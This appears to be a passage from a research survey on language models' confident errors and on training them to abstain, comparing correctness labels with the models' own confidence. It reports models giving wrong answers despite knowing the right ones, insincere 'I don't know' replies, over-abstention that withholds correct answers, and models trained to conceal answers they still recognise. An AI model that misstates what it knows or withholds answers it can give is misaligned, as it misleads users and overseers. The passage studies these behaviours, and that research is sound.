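Some confident errors are falsehoods the model has learned, such as a popular misconception or a misprint that many websites copied. In other cases, the model can answer a question correctly in one form but confidently gives a wrong answer when the form changes slightly. Better information would correct the first kind of error, but the second is harder to excuse as an honest mistake because the model already has the information.

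### Popular misconceptions

Much of the early evidence on learned falsehoods comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which tested models on questions that can lead people to give false answers, on subjects such as superstitions, nutrition and law. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if the false answers come from the training text, because a model that imitates the text better also imitates its errors better.

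That trend has since reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post, Lin, Chua and Evans report that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones. They estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet performs close to the human level on a new two-choice version of TruthfulQA.

It's not clear how much of the improvement reflects fewer false beliefs. Turner and Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version was meant to fix this, but in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) picked the true answer 68.9% of the time using only six features of the answers' wording. The most useful feature was the number of negative words. True answers to questions about myths tend to deny something, so a model can gain points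 by preferring denials.

Namjoo and colleagues also wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the cautious, negative wording. They trained a classifier on Llama 3.2 3B's internal representations of the TruthfulQA answers, and it picked the true answer in 27% of the new pairs, far below chance. Training it on a cleaned subset of TruthfulQA raised its accuracy to 45%.

A model can also go along with a misconception without holding it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) looked at health questions that contain a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases but went along with it in 73%, so it often did both. The TruthfulQA results suggest that capable models repeat fewer famous myths, but they provide little evidence about obscure falsehoods or how confident the models are.

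### How many errors are confident

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, measured confidence in five ways on two large sets of factual questions. Three of the measures were the average token probability, the agreement among repeated samples, and P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The other two were percentages the model stated, one along with its answer and one when asked afterwards.

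They call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's belief in it is higher than its average belief in its right answers to the same set of questions. This threshold is usually stricter than 50%, so it counts fewer errors as confident. It also differs between models, so the figures for two models don't refer to the same level of confidence.

The table gives the share of each model's wrong answers on TriviaQA that were above the threshold, in percent:

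| Model | Error rate | Token probability | Agreement among samples | P(True) | Stated with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 35.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4 | 32.2 | 53.2 | 77.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 48.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.7 | 23.4 | 41.9 | 71.9 | 29.8 |

The share of errors that are confident depends heavily on the measure. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it is under a quarter by one measure and nearly three quarters by another. When Xu and colleagues averaged the first three measures, the share was 17% and 23% for the two small models and 44% and 34% for the two large ones.

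Stated confidence is the least trustworthy of these measures. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four families reported more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. Stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance. A developer who based a belief target on it would train these models to keep many fabrications and withhold many correct answers.

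On the other three measures, the larger models made fewer errors but were confident in a larger share of them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a stricter test in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's default answer. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as model size increased, while the number of other errors fell sharply.

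Few of these errors seem to be misconceptions that every model picks up from the web. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. That comparison is demanding because the Llama model is five times as large and may have known more of the answers. In a looser comparison, Xu and colleagues kept an answer from Llama 3.1 8B only if at least one of three other models also gave it. This removed 41% of its confident errors and 65% of its other errors, so other models share its confident errors more often than its unsure ones. Some of the shared answers may be correct, with the mistake in the answer key.

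A model can become confident of something false even when its training examples contain no false answers. Xu and colleagues trained a model on 30,271 questions about invented entities, all with correct answers, and it still made 206 confident errors. For each error, the training set contained an average of 27 other questions with similar wording and identical answers. The researchers think these questions interfered with learning. If so, the errors are mix-ups, like confusing two poets with similar lives.

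### Training on confident errors

The correctness target assigns the label "I don't know" to questions for which the model has learned a false answer. Xu and colleagues tested how well models learn this. They took 10,000 TriviaQA questions, replaced wrong answers with "I don't know", and varied the share of these examples from 10% to 90%. With a share of 30%, close to its own error rate, Llama 3.1 8B declined 55% of the test questions it had confidently answered wrong and 82% of those it had answered wrong with less confidence. With a share of 10%, the figures were 22% and 44%, so confident errors were harder to train away in both cases.

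The correctness target looks better when confident errors are compared with right answers. At the 30% share, the model declined 41% of all the test questions, which implies that it declined a little over a quarter of the ones it used to get right. It declined the confident errors about twice as often. These errors are by definition above the average confidence of right answers, so if the model had relied on that confidence alone, it should have declined them less often. Training on the labels seems to have taught the model to use some sign of error that the confidence measure missed, though the model also lost many correct answers.

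The belief target does the opposite with a learned falsehood. In the form that Tjandra and colleagues use, it trains the model to repeat its own confident answer, which reinforces the error. Suppose a model names the wrong town in six samples out of ten and the right town in the other four. If the developer measures confidence by agreement among the samples and sets the threshold at 50%, the wrong town becomes the training answer. Training then raises the probability of the wrong town from 0.6 towards 1 and lowers that of the right town towards 0. If the developer measured the model's confidence again, they would find much less sign of doubt.

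The closest experimental support comes from another of Xu and colleagues' tests with invented entities, which mixed false answers into the training data. As the share of false data grew, confident errors rose quickly if the false answers to a question were identical, but rose more slowly, and in some cases fell, if the answers mostly differed. Self-training on confident errors also supplies identical false answers to a question. But the researchers supplied theirs from outside the model, with 20 altered versions of each question's answer, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for a model that trains once on its own answers.

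Defenders of the belief target would rather correct false beliefs by other means, such as a search tool, and the evidence supports this. When Xu and colleagues gave models 20 relevant passages with each question, Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors fell by 65% and its other errors by 68%. For Mistral 7B, the reductions were 72% and 55%. A delusion in the psychiatric sense resists contrary evidence, so "delusion" isn't a good name for these errors. The researchers also found that models asked to reconsider were more likely to insist on confident errors than on other errors, but that test gave the models no new evidence, so it mostly confirmed that they were confident.

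However, the researchers supplied passages for every question. A model that searches only when it is unsure would skip the search on questions where it is confident but wrong.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, set learned falsehoods aside and looked for the second kind of confident error. Their procedure has four steps:

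1. Ask the model a question six times, once taking its most likely answer and five times sampling with some randomness. Count the answer as known only if all six replies match the key.
2. Ask the question again after a small change to the prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project.
3. Keep the known questions that the model now gets wrong.
4. Measure the model's certainty in each wrong answer and compare it with a threshold.

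The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, treating wrong answers above it and right answers below it as equally bad. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold.

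One of their prompts contained deliberate spelling mistakes and told the model that a mediocre score was good enough, so the errors might have been a response to odd instructions. The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate, and the errors persisted. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Models got 4–14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set. Under the ordinary prompts, the model's certainty was above the threshold in 9–43% of such errors.

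Each of these percentages is a share of a share. Multiplying the rates for Mistral 7B under ordinary prompts shows that the model made confident errors of this kind on about 0.6% of all TriviaQA questions and 1.1% of the questions in the other set. Under Xu and colleagues' token-probability measure, an earlier Mistral 7B made confident errors of every kind on 14.6% of TriviaQA questions. The versions and thresholds differ, and the six-out-of-six rule leaves out facts that the model gets right only some of the time, but the second kind still looks much rarer than the first.

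The threshold for "high certainty" can also be lower than the term suggests. For one version of Mistral 7B, it was a probability of about 0.5, and about 20% of the errors were above it. In the version trained further to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. This training therefore made the model's certainty a worse guide to whether an answer was correct.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models had the knowledge by adjusting the models' activations in the direction that separates right answers from errors. This adjustment can't add facts, so it should help only when the model already has the fact. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of the errors on questions the models had failed all six times. The difference supports distinguishing errors made despite knowledge from errors made through ignorance, although most of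 the errors on known questions remained.

There is little sign that larger models are less prone to confident errors. Gemma 2 27B made its errors with as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more, though this comparison doesn't cover how many errors each made. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports results for newer models that had to tell pairs of candidates apart. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew both candidates, it was still wrong 2.6% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was wrong 6.3% of the time. Those rates are low, but because the models usually knew both candidates, such cases made up 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors and 53% of GPT-5.2's. The models often stated high confidence in their wrong answers, though usually less than in their right ones.

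When a model errs despite knowing the right answer, Simhi and colleagues call the error dishonest in Evans and colleagues' sense, because the answer doesn't match what the model knows. That seems too strong, since a polite request for accuracy gives the model no reason to misstate Greenland's national animal. The MASK benchmark credits a model with a belief only if its answers are consistent when nothing pushes it to lie. By that standard, a model that answers "polar bear" to one neutral prompt and "arctic fox" to another has no settled belief, even though it is highly confident in each answer.

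For these questions, what either target teaches depends on which prompt the developer uses. If the model answers "polar bear" under that prompt, both targets train it to give that answer. If it answers "arctic fox", the belief target trains it to repeat the mistake, and the correctness target trains it to say that it doesn't know something it can recall under another prompt. A developer could avoid both outcomes by asking each question under several prompts. If the answers disagreed, the belief target would count that as low confidence, and the model would learn to decline. A developer with an answer key would do better still to train the model on the right answer. The model has already learned the fact, so this avoids the usual objection, raised by R-Tuning, that such training teaches a model to produce facts it never learned.

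### Are wrong answers seldom false beliefs?

Yang and colleagues' case for correctness labels relies on the hypothesis that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is more likely to be made up than to be a false belief. The token-probability measure supports this, since 68–79% of the TriviaQA errors were below the threshold for each model Xu and colleagues tested. But on P(True), most of the two largest models' errors were above the threshold. The hypothesis is most likely to hold for small models, and Yang and colleagues tested it on a model with 13 billion parameters. Even for small models, false beliefs can't be called rare, because a fifth or more of the errors would usually count as confident.

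Counting confident errors can overstate how many false beliefs a model has, because some of these errors are mix-ups between similar questions, some disappear when the prompt changes, and some are correct answers that the key marks as wrong. The count can also miss false beliefs. Xu and colleagues' threshold is high, so a false belief that the model holds a little less firmly than its average right answer counts as an ordinary error. No one has separated these cases well enough to say what share of errors are false beliefs.

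Larger models make fewer of the errors they are unsure of, which Kalai and colleagues explain as guesses, but their self-consistent errors persist. This trend is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than any single figure, because the hypothesis explains a smaller share of errors as models improve. A developer who labels all of a strong model's errors "I don't know" may be training it to deny having beliefs that it has.

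## Do correctness labels teach more than the model's own confidence?

As the earlier derivation showed, correctness labels can teach a model more than its own confidence does only if the model learns to detect signs of error that its confidence doesn't reflect. Several research groups have trained the same models once on correctness labels and once on their own confidence to compare the results.

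### The same recipe with either kind of label

The experiment that most closely tests this is from August 2026, by Asaria and colleagues. They trained each of six open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, twice. Both times, the model learned to repeat its own answer to some questions and to say "I'm not sure" to the rest. One version used "I'm not sure" for the questions whose answers had the lowest average token log-probability, and the other used it for the questions the model had answered wrongly.

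The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. The researchers used 700 for training and 700 for testing. No person, place or thing appeared in both sets, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering which subjects it had failed on. Gemma 2 27B, a larger model from a third family, judged the test answers. A model can lower its error rate by answering only the questions it is surest of, so the researchers set the confidence threshold to make both versions answer roughly the same share. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that each version got wrong, with the confidence version's coverage in the last column.

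| Model | Untrained | Trained to repeat all its answers | Correctness labels | Confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7 | 74.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 55.3 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5 | 46.1 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9 | 75.0 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 66.1 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9 | 58.0 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19 |

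The confidence version made fewer errors than the correctness version for five of the six models, but the gap was never more than four percentage points, and the 95% intervals overlapped in every case. Asaria and colleagues therefore report that the two versions were on par. As a control, they trained models harder on the low-confidence questions instead of teaching them to decline. This did not reduce errors, so the improvement came from abstaining, not extra practice.

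Overlapping intervals don't show that the two kinds of label are equally good. Qwen3 4B answered only about 63 test questions, so by a rough calculation the interval around its 18.5% extends about ten points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a formal equivalence test as the next step. They also trained each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

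The comparison may have favoured confidence in two ways. The versions trained on correctness labels answered roughly 15–50% of the questions, so the 8% and 9% for the two smaller Qwen models are not a close match. The training labels also came from comparing text with the answer key, which is cruder than using a judge.

Coverage was low throughout the matched comparison. If the untrained models answered nearly everything, the confidence versions withheld between about two fifths and four fifths of the untrained models' correct answers. Most developers would want a model that answers more, and confident errors would then matter more. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were wrong answers with confidence too high to flag. That figure must come from a looser threshold, because at matched coverage the models answered only 2–7% of all questions wrongly. Correctness labels also have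 the best chance of helping at looser thresholds, which the matched comparison hardly tested, because they don't train the model to repeat its confident errors.

An and colleagues made a similar comparison between R-Tuning, which splits the questions by correctness, and a variant that splits them by a probe's prediction of whether the model will answer correctly. They scored both on reliability, which combines how well a model answers the questions it knows with how well it declines the rest. On TriviaQA, R-Tuning scored 74.4 out of 100 for Llama 3 8B and 75.0 for Qwen3 8B. The variant scored 73.4 or 75.7 for Llama and 73.3 or 74.1 for Qwen, depending on where the researchers read the activations. Neither method was consistently ahead on three other question sets.

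This experiment suggests that a correctness label adds little beyond what a simple classifier can already extract from the activations. It doesn't compare labels with pure confidence, because the probe was trained on correctness labels. When An and colleagues kept only the quarter of the training questions on which the probe was most certain, reliability on TriviaQA rose to as much as 77.1 for Llama and 77.6 for Qwen. They attribute the gain to dropping borderline questions, where lucky guesses and badly formatted answers make correctness a noisy measure of the model's knowledge.

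All these experiments used short factual questions, on which confidence is fairly informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and 50 from AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, agreement among samples had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with correctness, and neither the model's stated confidence nor its own estimate correlated more strongly. Every signal was weak on AIME. A belief target would be much less informative on questions like these.

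### A thousand labels after half a million questions without them

A developer can also use both kinds of label. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, argue that correctness labels do two jobs. They teach a model to report how sure it is, and they correct that report against the facts. Only the second job needs an answer key, so their method, EliCal (elicitation, then calibration), separates the two:

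1. The model answers each of about 568,000 questions once in its default way and twenty times with random sampling. The training target is the share of the twenty samples that mean the same as the default answer. The model learns to predict this share from the question alone, before it answers.
2. For 1,000 of the questions, the target becomes the model's expected accuracy, scored against the answer key. Training continues from where the first stage ended.

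Training updates only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed, which protects the model's ability to answer. The result is a confidence score, so the developer still has to choose the score below which the model declines to answer.

Ni and colleagues took the questions from HonestyBench, a collection they built from ten public question sets. Five supplied questions for both training and testing, and the other five only for testing. They measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B on the five sets it trained on:

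| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | ParaRel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples, no training | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| First stage only | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 labels only | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Both stages, 1,000 labels | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 560,000 labels only | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

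With 1,000 labels, EliCal reached about 98% of the score from training on 560,000 labels alone. Random guessing would reach 58% of that score, so measured from chance the figure is about 95%. Confidence doesn't account for all of this, since training on agreement alone gave 0.71 and the 1,000 labels then added 0.13. Without that first stage, the same labels gave only 0.73. A model that has already learned to report its confidence therefore still benefits from correctness labels, but it needs very few of them.

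In the other headline result, full labelling beat agreement among samples, the best label-free method, by over 17% (0.86 against 0.74). These are averages weighted by the size of each question set. About three quarters of the gain came from 2Wiki, whose questions require combining several facts, and most of the rest came from ParaRel. Full labelling added nothing on TriviaQA. Agreement was barely better than chance on 2Wiki, so a belief target based on it would have failed there.

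The gain also appeared on the five sets that supplied no training questions, where the average rose from 0.70 to 0.86. On PopQA the score rose from 0.70 to 0.92. This is hard to reconcile with the parity that Asaria and colleagues found, because more than half of their questions came from PopQA. Their confidence measure, the average token probability, scored 0.75 on PopQA in Ni and colleagues' test, while a model trained on 1,000 labels, none from PopQA, scored 0.86. The models and training methods differ, but the comparison at matched coverage may have been too small and too conservative to detect such an advantage.

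Labels were less useful when the question format changed. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the model trained on 560,000 labels alone did worse than the one trained in two stages. Ni and colleagues conclude that a model's own signals carry over to unfamiliar tasks better than task-specific labels. The main pattern also held for a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.75 with agreement alone, 0.84 with both stages and 1,000 labels, and 0.87 with full labelling.

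### A confidence threshold chosen with an answer key

The earliest of these comparisons, by Tjandra and colleagues in 2024, favoured confidence. They trained Llama 3 8B to decline either the questions it had got wrong or those whose semantic entropy was above a threshold. Each model trained on 2,000 questions from one of several sets, or on three sets combined. To count both errors and needless abstentions, they measured how far each model was from one that answers everything correctly:

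distance = √[(*I*² + (*D* − *C*)²) / (2*D*²)]

Here *D* is the number of questions, *C* the number answered correctly and *I* the number answered wrongly. A model that answers every question correctly scores 0, one that is always wrong scores 1, and one that declines every question scores 0.71.

Semantic entropy did better than correctness labels in all four comparisons, with scores 7–9% lower (the score is a distance, so lower is better). On new questions from familiar sets, semantic entropy scored 0.364 against 0.399 for sentence-length answers and 0.428 against 0.469 for short answers. On unfamiliar sets, the corresponding scores were 0.406 against 0.438 and 0.473 against 0.508. The paper's larger figure, a reduction of up to 30.1%, comes from a comparison with plain entropy.

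However, semantic entropy still needed some correctness labels. The researchers trained models at nine entropy thresholds and kept the one with the shortest distance on 500 validation questions, and they needed the answer key to calculate that distance. Training on correctness labels involves no threshold, so that method got one attempt while semantic entropy got nine. Semantic entropy had a further advantage on familiar sets, because those results come from the same validation questions the researchers used to choose the threshold. The results on unfamiliar sets avoid this second problem and are better evidence.

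Semantic entropy's advantage also depended on having a large model, Llama 3 70B, decide which replies meant the same thing. When a smaller model did this, semantic entropy scored 0.411 (lower is better) for sentence-length answers on familiar sets, worse than correctness labels. The untrained model scored 0.380, so training on either kind of label had made it worse. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that they used too few training examples and changed too little of the model. If so, the experiment may not show what either kind of label can do.

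In practice, their method resembles EliCal. It sorts the training questions by confidence and uses a few hundred graded answers to set how cautious the model should be. Asaria and colleagues also relied on labels to set their threshold, which they chose to match the coverage of the model trained on correctness. A developer with no graded answers could still rank questions by confidence, but wouldn't know what error rate to expect above any given threshold.

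### Learning which kinds of question go wrong

Correctness labels might teach the model which kinds of question it gets wrong, as in the earlier example of the minor poets. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) treat such cues as shortcuts. They found that Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ParaRel depended heavily on the subject area, tending towards 0% in some areas and 100% in others. A model could therefore learn when to decline ParaRel questions by recognising the subject area, without detecting whether it knows the particular fact.

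This may explain part of R-Tuning's success on ParaRel and the large gain from labels in HonestyBench. The experiments in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) fit the same explanation. An and Xu trained two models on ParaRel using correctness labels, plain entropy or semantic entropy, and then tested them on ParaRel and three other question sets. Their reliability scores, out of 100, use the same measure as An and colleagues' later experiments:

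| Model and test questions | Correctness labels | Plain entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ParaRel | 79.0 | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 49.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 43.5 | 44.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 39.5 | 49.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ParaRel | 82.7 | 70.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 54.4 | 51.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 38.7 | 46.7 | 47.2 |
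| Qwen 2.5 7B, SciQ | 48.3 | 47.8 | 54.0 |

Correctness labels did best on ParaRel for both models. Among the other datasets, they did best only on TriviaQA. At least one kind of entropy did better on Natural Questions and on the science questions in SciQ. If a model learns from labels which ParaRel subjects to avoid, that would help it little on other questions.

It's debatable whether such a cue is a fault. People who know they are bad at history have good reason to doubt their answers to history questions, and a model that declines for the same reason helps its user. Seo and colleagues want a model to recognise the individual facts it knows, even in a subject where it is usually wrong. A model that declines questions based on their subject will withhold those facts. It may also learn to answer any question with two options, because random guesses on those are right half the time.

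In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict whether their own answers were right. They found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat methods that used no labels. They also tested whether the models had learned to assess how well an answer fits the question, or only which topics often go wrong. They compare the second possibility to predicting how often a friend makes mistakes in each language she speaks from a record of her past mistakes, without understanding any of the languages.

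To separate the two, they kept the questions and the correctness labels but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones. A model trained on these examples could learn only which questions tend to be answered wrongly. It did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than a fully trained model that had seen them. Topics therefore explain only part of the benefit of labels. The fully trained models also did about as well on social science as on other subjects, although their training data contained almost no social science, so they can't have relied only on remembering which subjects tend to be answered wrongly.

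Kapoor and colleagues' models were given the answer they were assessing. A model trained by R-Tuning has to choose between answering and saying "I don't know" before it has written anything, so its choice may depend more on the kind of question.

### Predicting a model's errors from outside

If labels taught a model to use information that only it has, it should learn to predict its own errors better than another model does. Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite in one case, where Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did.

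In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with larger models, training Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both its own and Llama's, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When they could see only the questions, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting a right answer would have worked equally well, and the two figures are little evidence of whether Llama has any special knowledge of itself.

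In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. It predicted its own errors with an AUROC of 0.87, up from 0.84 when trained only on its own answers. The larger training set may explain some of the improvement, but the other models' results were clearly useful. The same predictor reached 0.88 on Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never trained on, while a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini's answers reached 0.85.

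A few labels were also enough to adjust the confidence level here. The predictor trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average. Adjusting them with 5% of the TriviaQA labels reduced the average error to about 3 points.

These results suggest that much of what labels teach is about questions in general, not about the particular model. But Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that models of similar size both succeed or both fail on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe on one model's activations can therefore predict another model's errors fairly well just by predicting its own model's errors, so the usual test would miss any private information that each model had about itself.

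The researchers trained probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using each model's activations on a question to predict whether it and the other models would answer correctly. Across all the test questions, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than the other models' activations did. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model in a pair got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations were then the better predictor for every model and question set, but in mathematics they had no advantage. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from activations reflecting whether the model has retrieved the fact.

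The advantage was small, closing only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and perfect prediction. The three original models' own probes scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, little better than chance, if we work back from the figures in a version of the test that added a fourth model. Models seem to have some private information about what they know, but it adds little on the questions where it would matter most.

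Models may also fail to use information that is plain in their own text. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models twenty times whether they could answer a question correctly and compared the share of "yes" replies with a very simple classifier. The classifier had learned from correctness labels to predict errors from features of the models' written reasoning, such as its length and the number of words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". Some version of the classifier predicted correctness better than the share of "yes" replies in every case except GPT-4o on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

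The activations also contain information that simpler measures miss. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe on a model's activations predicted which errors the model could correct when given another chance, while signals from its outward behaviour could not. A belief target based on token probabilities would not use that information, and a probe that extracts it has to be trained on correctness labels.

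## When "I don't know" is itself insincere

Training on correctness labels can teach a model to decline some questions it would have answered confidently and wrongly. The model then makes fewer errors, but it says "I don't know" about things it is sure of. "I don't know" is a statement about the speaker, so it can be dishonest even when it prevents an error.

Suppose a model names Lyon as a poet's birthplace in all ten samples, but she was born in Marseille. If knowledge requires truth, the model doesn't know where she was born, so "I don't know" would be true. It would still be insincere, because the model takes itself to know and would be saying something it believes is false.

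A statement that happens to be true can still be a lie under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. That definition, like the one behind MASK, depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is false. Some philosophers disagree, and a model trained to decline to answer may not intend to deceive, so "insincere" is a safer word than "lying".

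For the hundred invented questions, "I don't know" would have the following status:

| What the model would have answered | Questions | Is "I don't know" true? | Is it sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 50 | No | No |
| Confident error | 10 | Yes | No |
| Lucky guess | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Unsure and wrong | 28 | Yes | Yes |

A model that followed the belief target perfectly would say "I don't know" 40 times, always sincerely. One that followed the correctness target perfectly would say it 38 times, and it would be true every time but insincere in ten cases.

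This argument holds only if the model is very confident. A model that is 80% sure of Lyon might sincerely say it doesn't know, because knowing seems to require more confidence than that. The training must also teach the model to decline questions it would confidently get wrong, which it sometimes does. Xu and colleagues' Llama model learned to decline 55% of them. If a model can't tell its confident errors from its confident right answers and samples its responses, it will decline about ten of 60 new questions it is confident about. It would have got about eight of those ten right, so "I don't know" would usually be false as well as insincere.

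### Whether training lowers the confidence too

A defender of the correctness target can reply that training may change what the model believes. A model that learns to decline questions about minor poets may also come to doubt its answers about them, in which case its "I don't know" would be sincere.

Training can improve a model's estimates of its own accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the confidence that models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy before training, while confidence measured by a probe on their activations had a correlation of 0.73 after training. Because confidence was measured differently in each case, the comparison doesn't show that any model came to doubt a particular answer.

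Models that learn to withhold answers often still retain them. The model that Che and colleagues trained until it declined nearly everything could still solve the problems when forced to answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method that checks whether a suspect reacts to a detail only the culprit would recognise. The adapted method gives a model a question with several candidate answers and uses the model's internal states to identify which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method found the recognised answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25. When prompts or training made models hide answers, recognition was still between 0.85 and 0.93. However, that training was designed to make models conceal answers, and training a model on its own errors might affect its beliefs more.

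A developer can check whether "I don't know" is sincere by measuring the model's confidence in the withheld answer before and after training. If its confidence in Lyon has fallen from 95% to 40%, the reply is sincere. If it is still 95%, the training has changed only what the model says.

### Other ways to decline

The models that Asaria and colleagues trained on correctness labels learned to say "I'm not sure". When a model is confident in a wrong answer, saying this is worse than saying "I don't know", because the model is sure, which makes the statement false as well as insincere.

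"My answers on this topic are often wrong" could be both true and sincere. A person can feel sure of a childhood memory while accepting that such memories often mislead. These attitudes are in some tension, because a speaker who believes that half her answers about minor poets are wrong should be less sure of the answer "Lyon" unless she has a special reason to trust it. The model must also have learned how often its answers on the topic are wrong. If a developer trains it to give this sentence in response to every question it got wrong, it may repeat the sentence on topics where it is usually right.

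Some models may be better at reporting how well they know a topic than whether they know a single fact. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), GPT-4o's stated confidence correlated at 0.31 with how famous the subject was and only 0.21 with whether the model knew the fact. For Claude, the two correlations were about 0.38 and 0.39. Among obscure subjects, knowing the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in the models' stated confidence. GPT-4o might therefore have better grounds for saying that it often makes mistakes about obscure people than for saying that it doesn't know a particular fact about one of them.

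The model could also answer and state its confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls a model's expressed uncertainty faithful if it matches the model's internal state, whether or not the answer is correct. By this standard, the model should say it is about 95% sure of Lyon, which is sincere but still gives the user the wrong town.

"I don't know" also leaves open whether the model lacks the answer or the question has none. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that the two cases involve different internal signals. On real user questions, some with false premises, a classifier using the models' confidence in their answers scored 0.50 to 0.58 at spotting the false premises, where 0.5 is chance, while one using their activations scored 0.69 to 0.73. A model that declines only when its confidence is low would therefore answer many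 questions that it should challenge. A model that detects a false premise should say so, because "I don't know" would suggest that an answer exists.

### When an extra option triggers abstention

A model can also decline for reasons that have little to do with the question. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem listed facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and the facts always settled it. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two problem sets. On four-option multiple-choice exams, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

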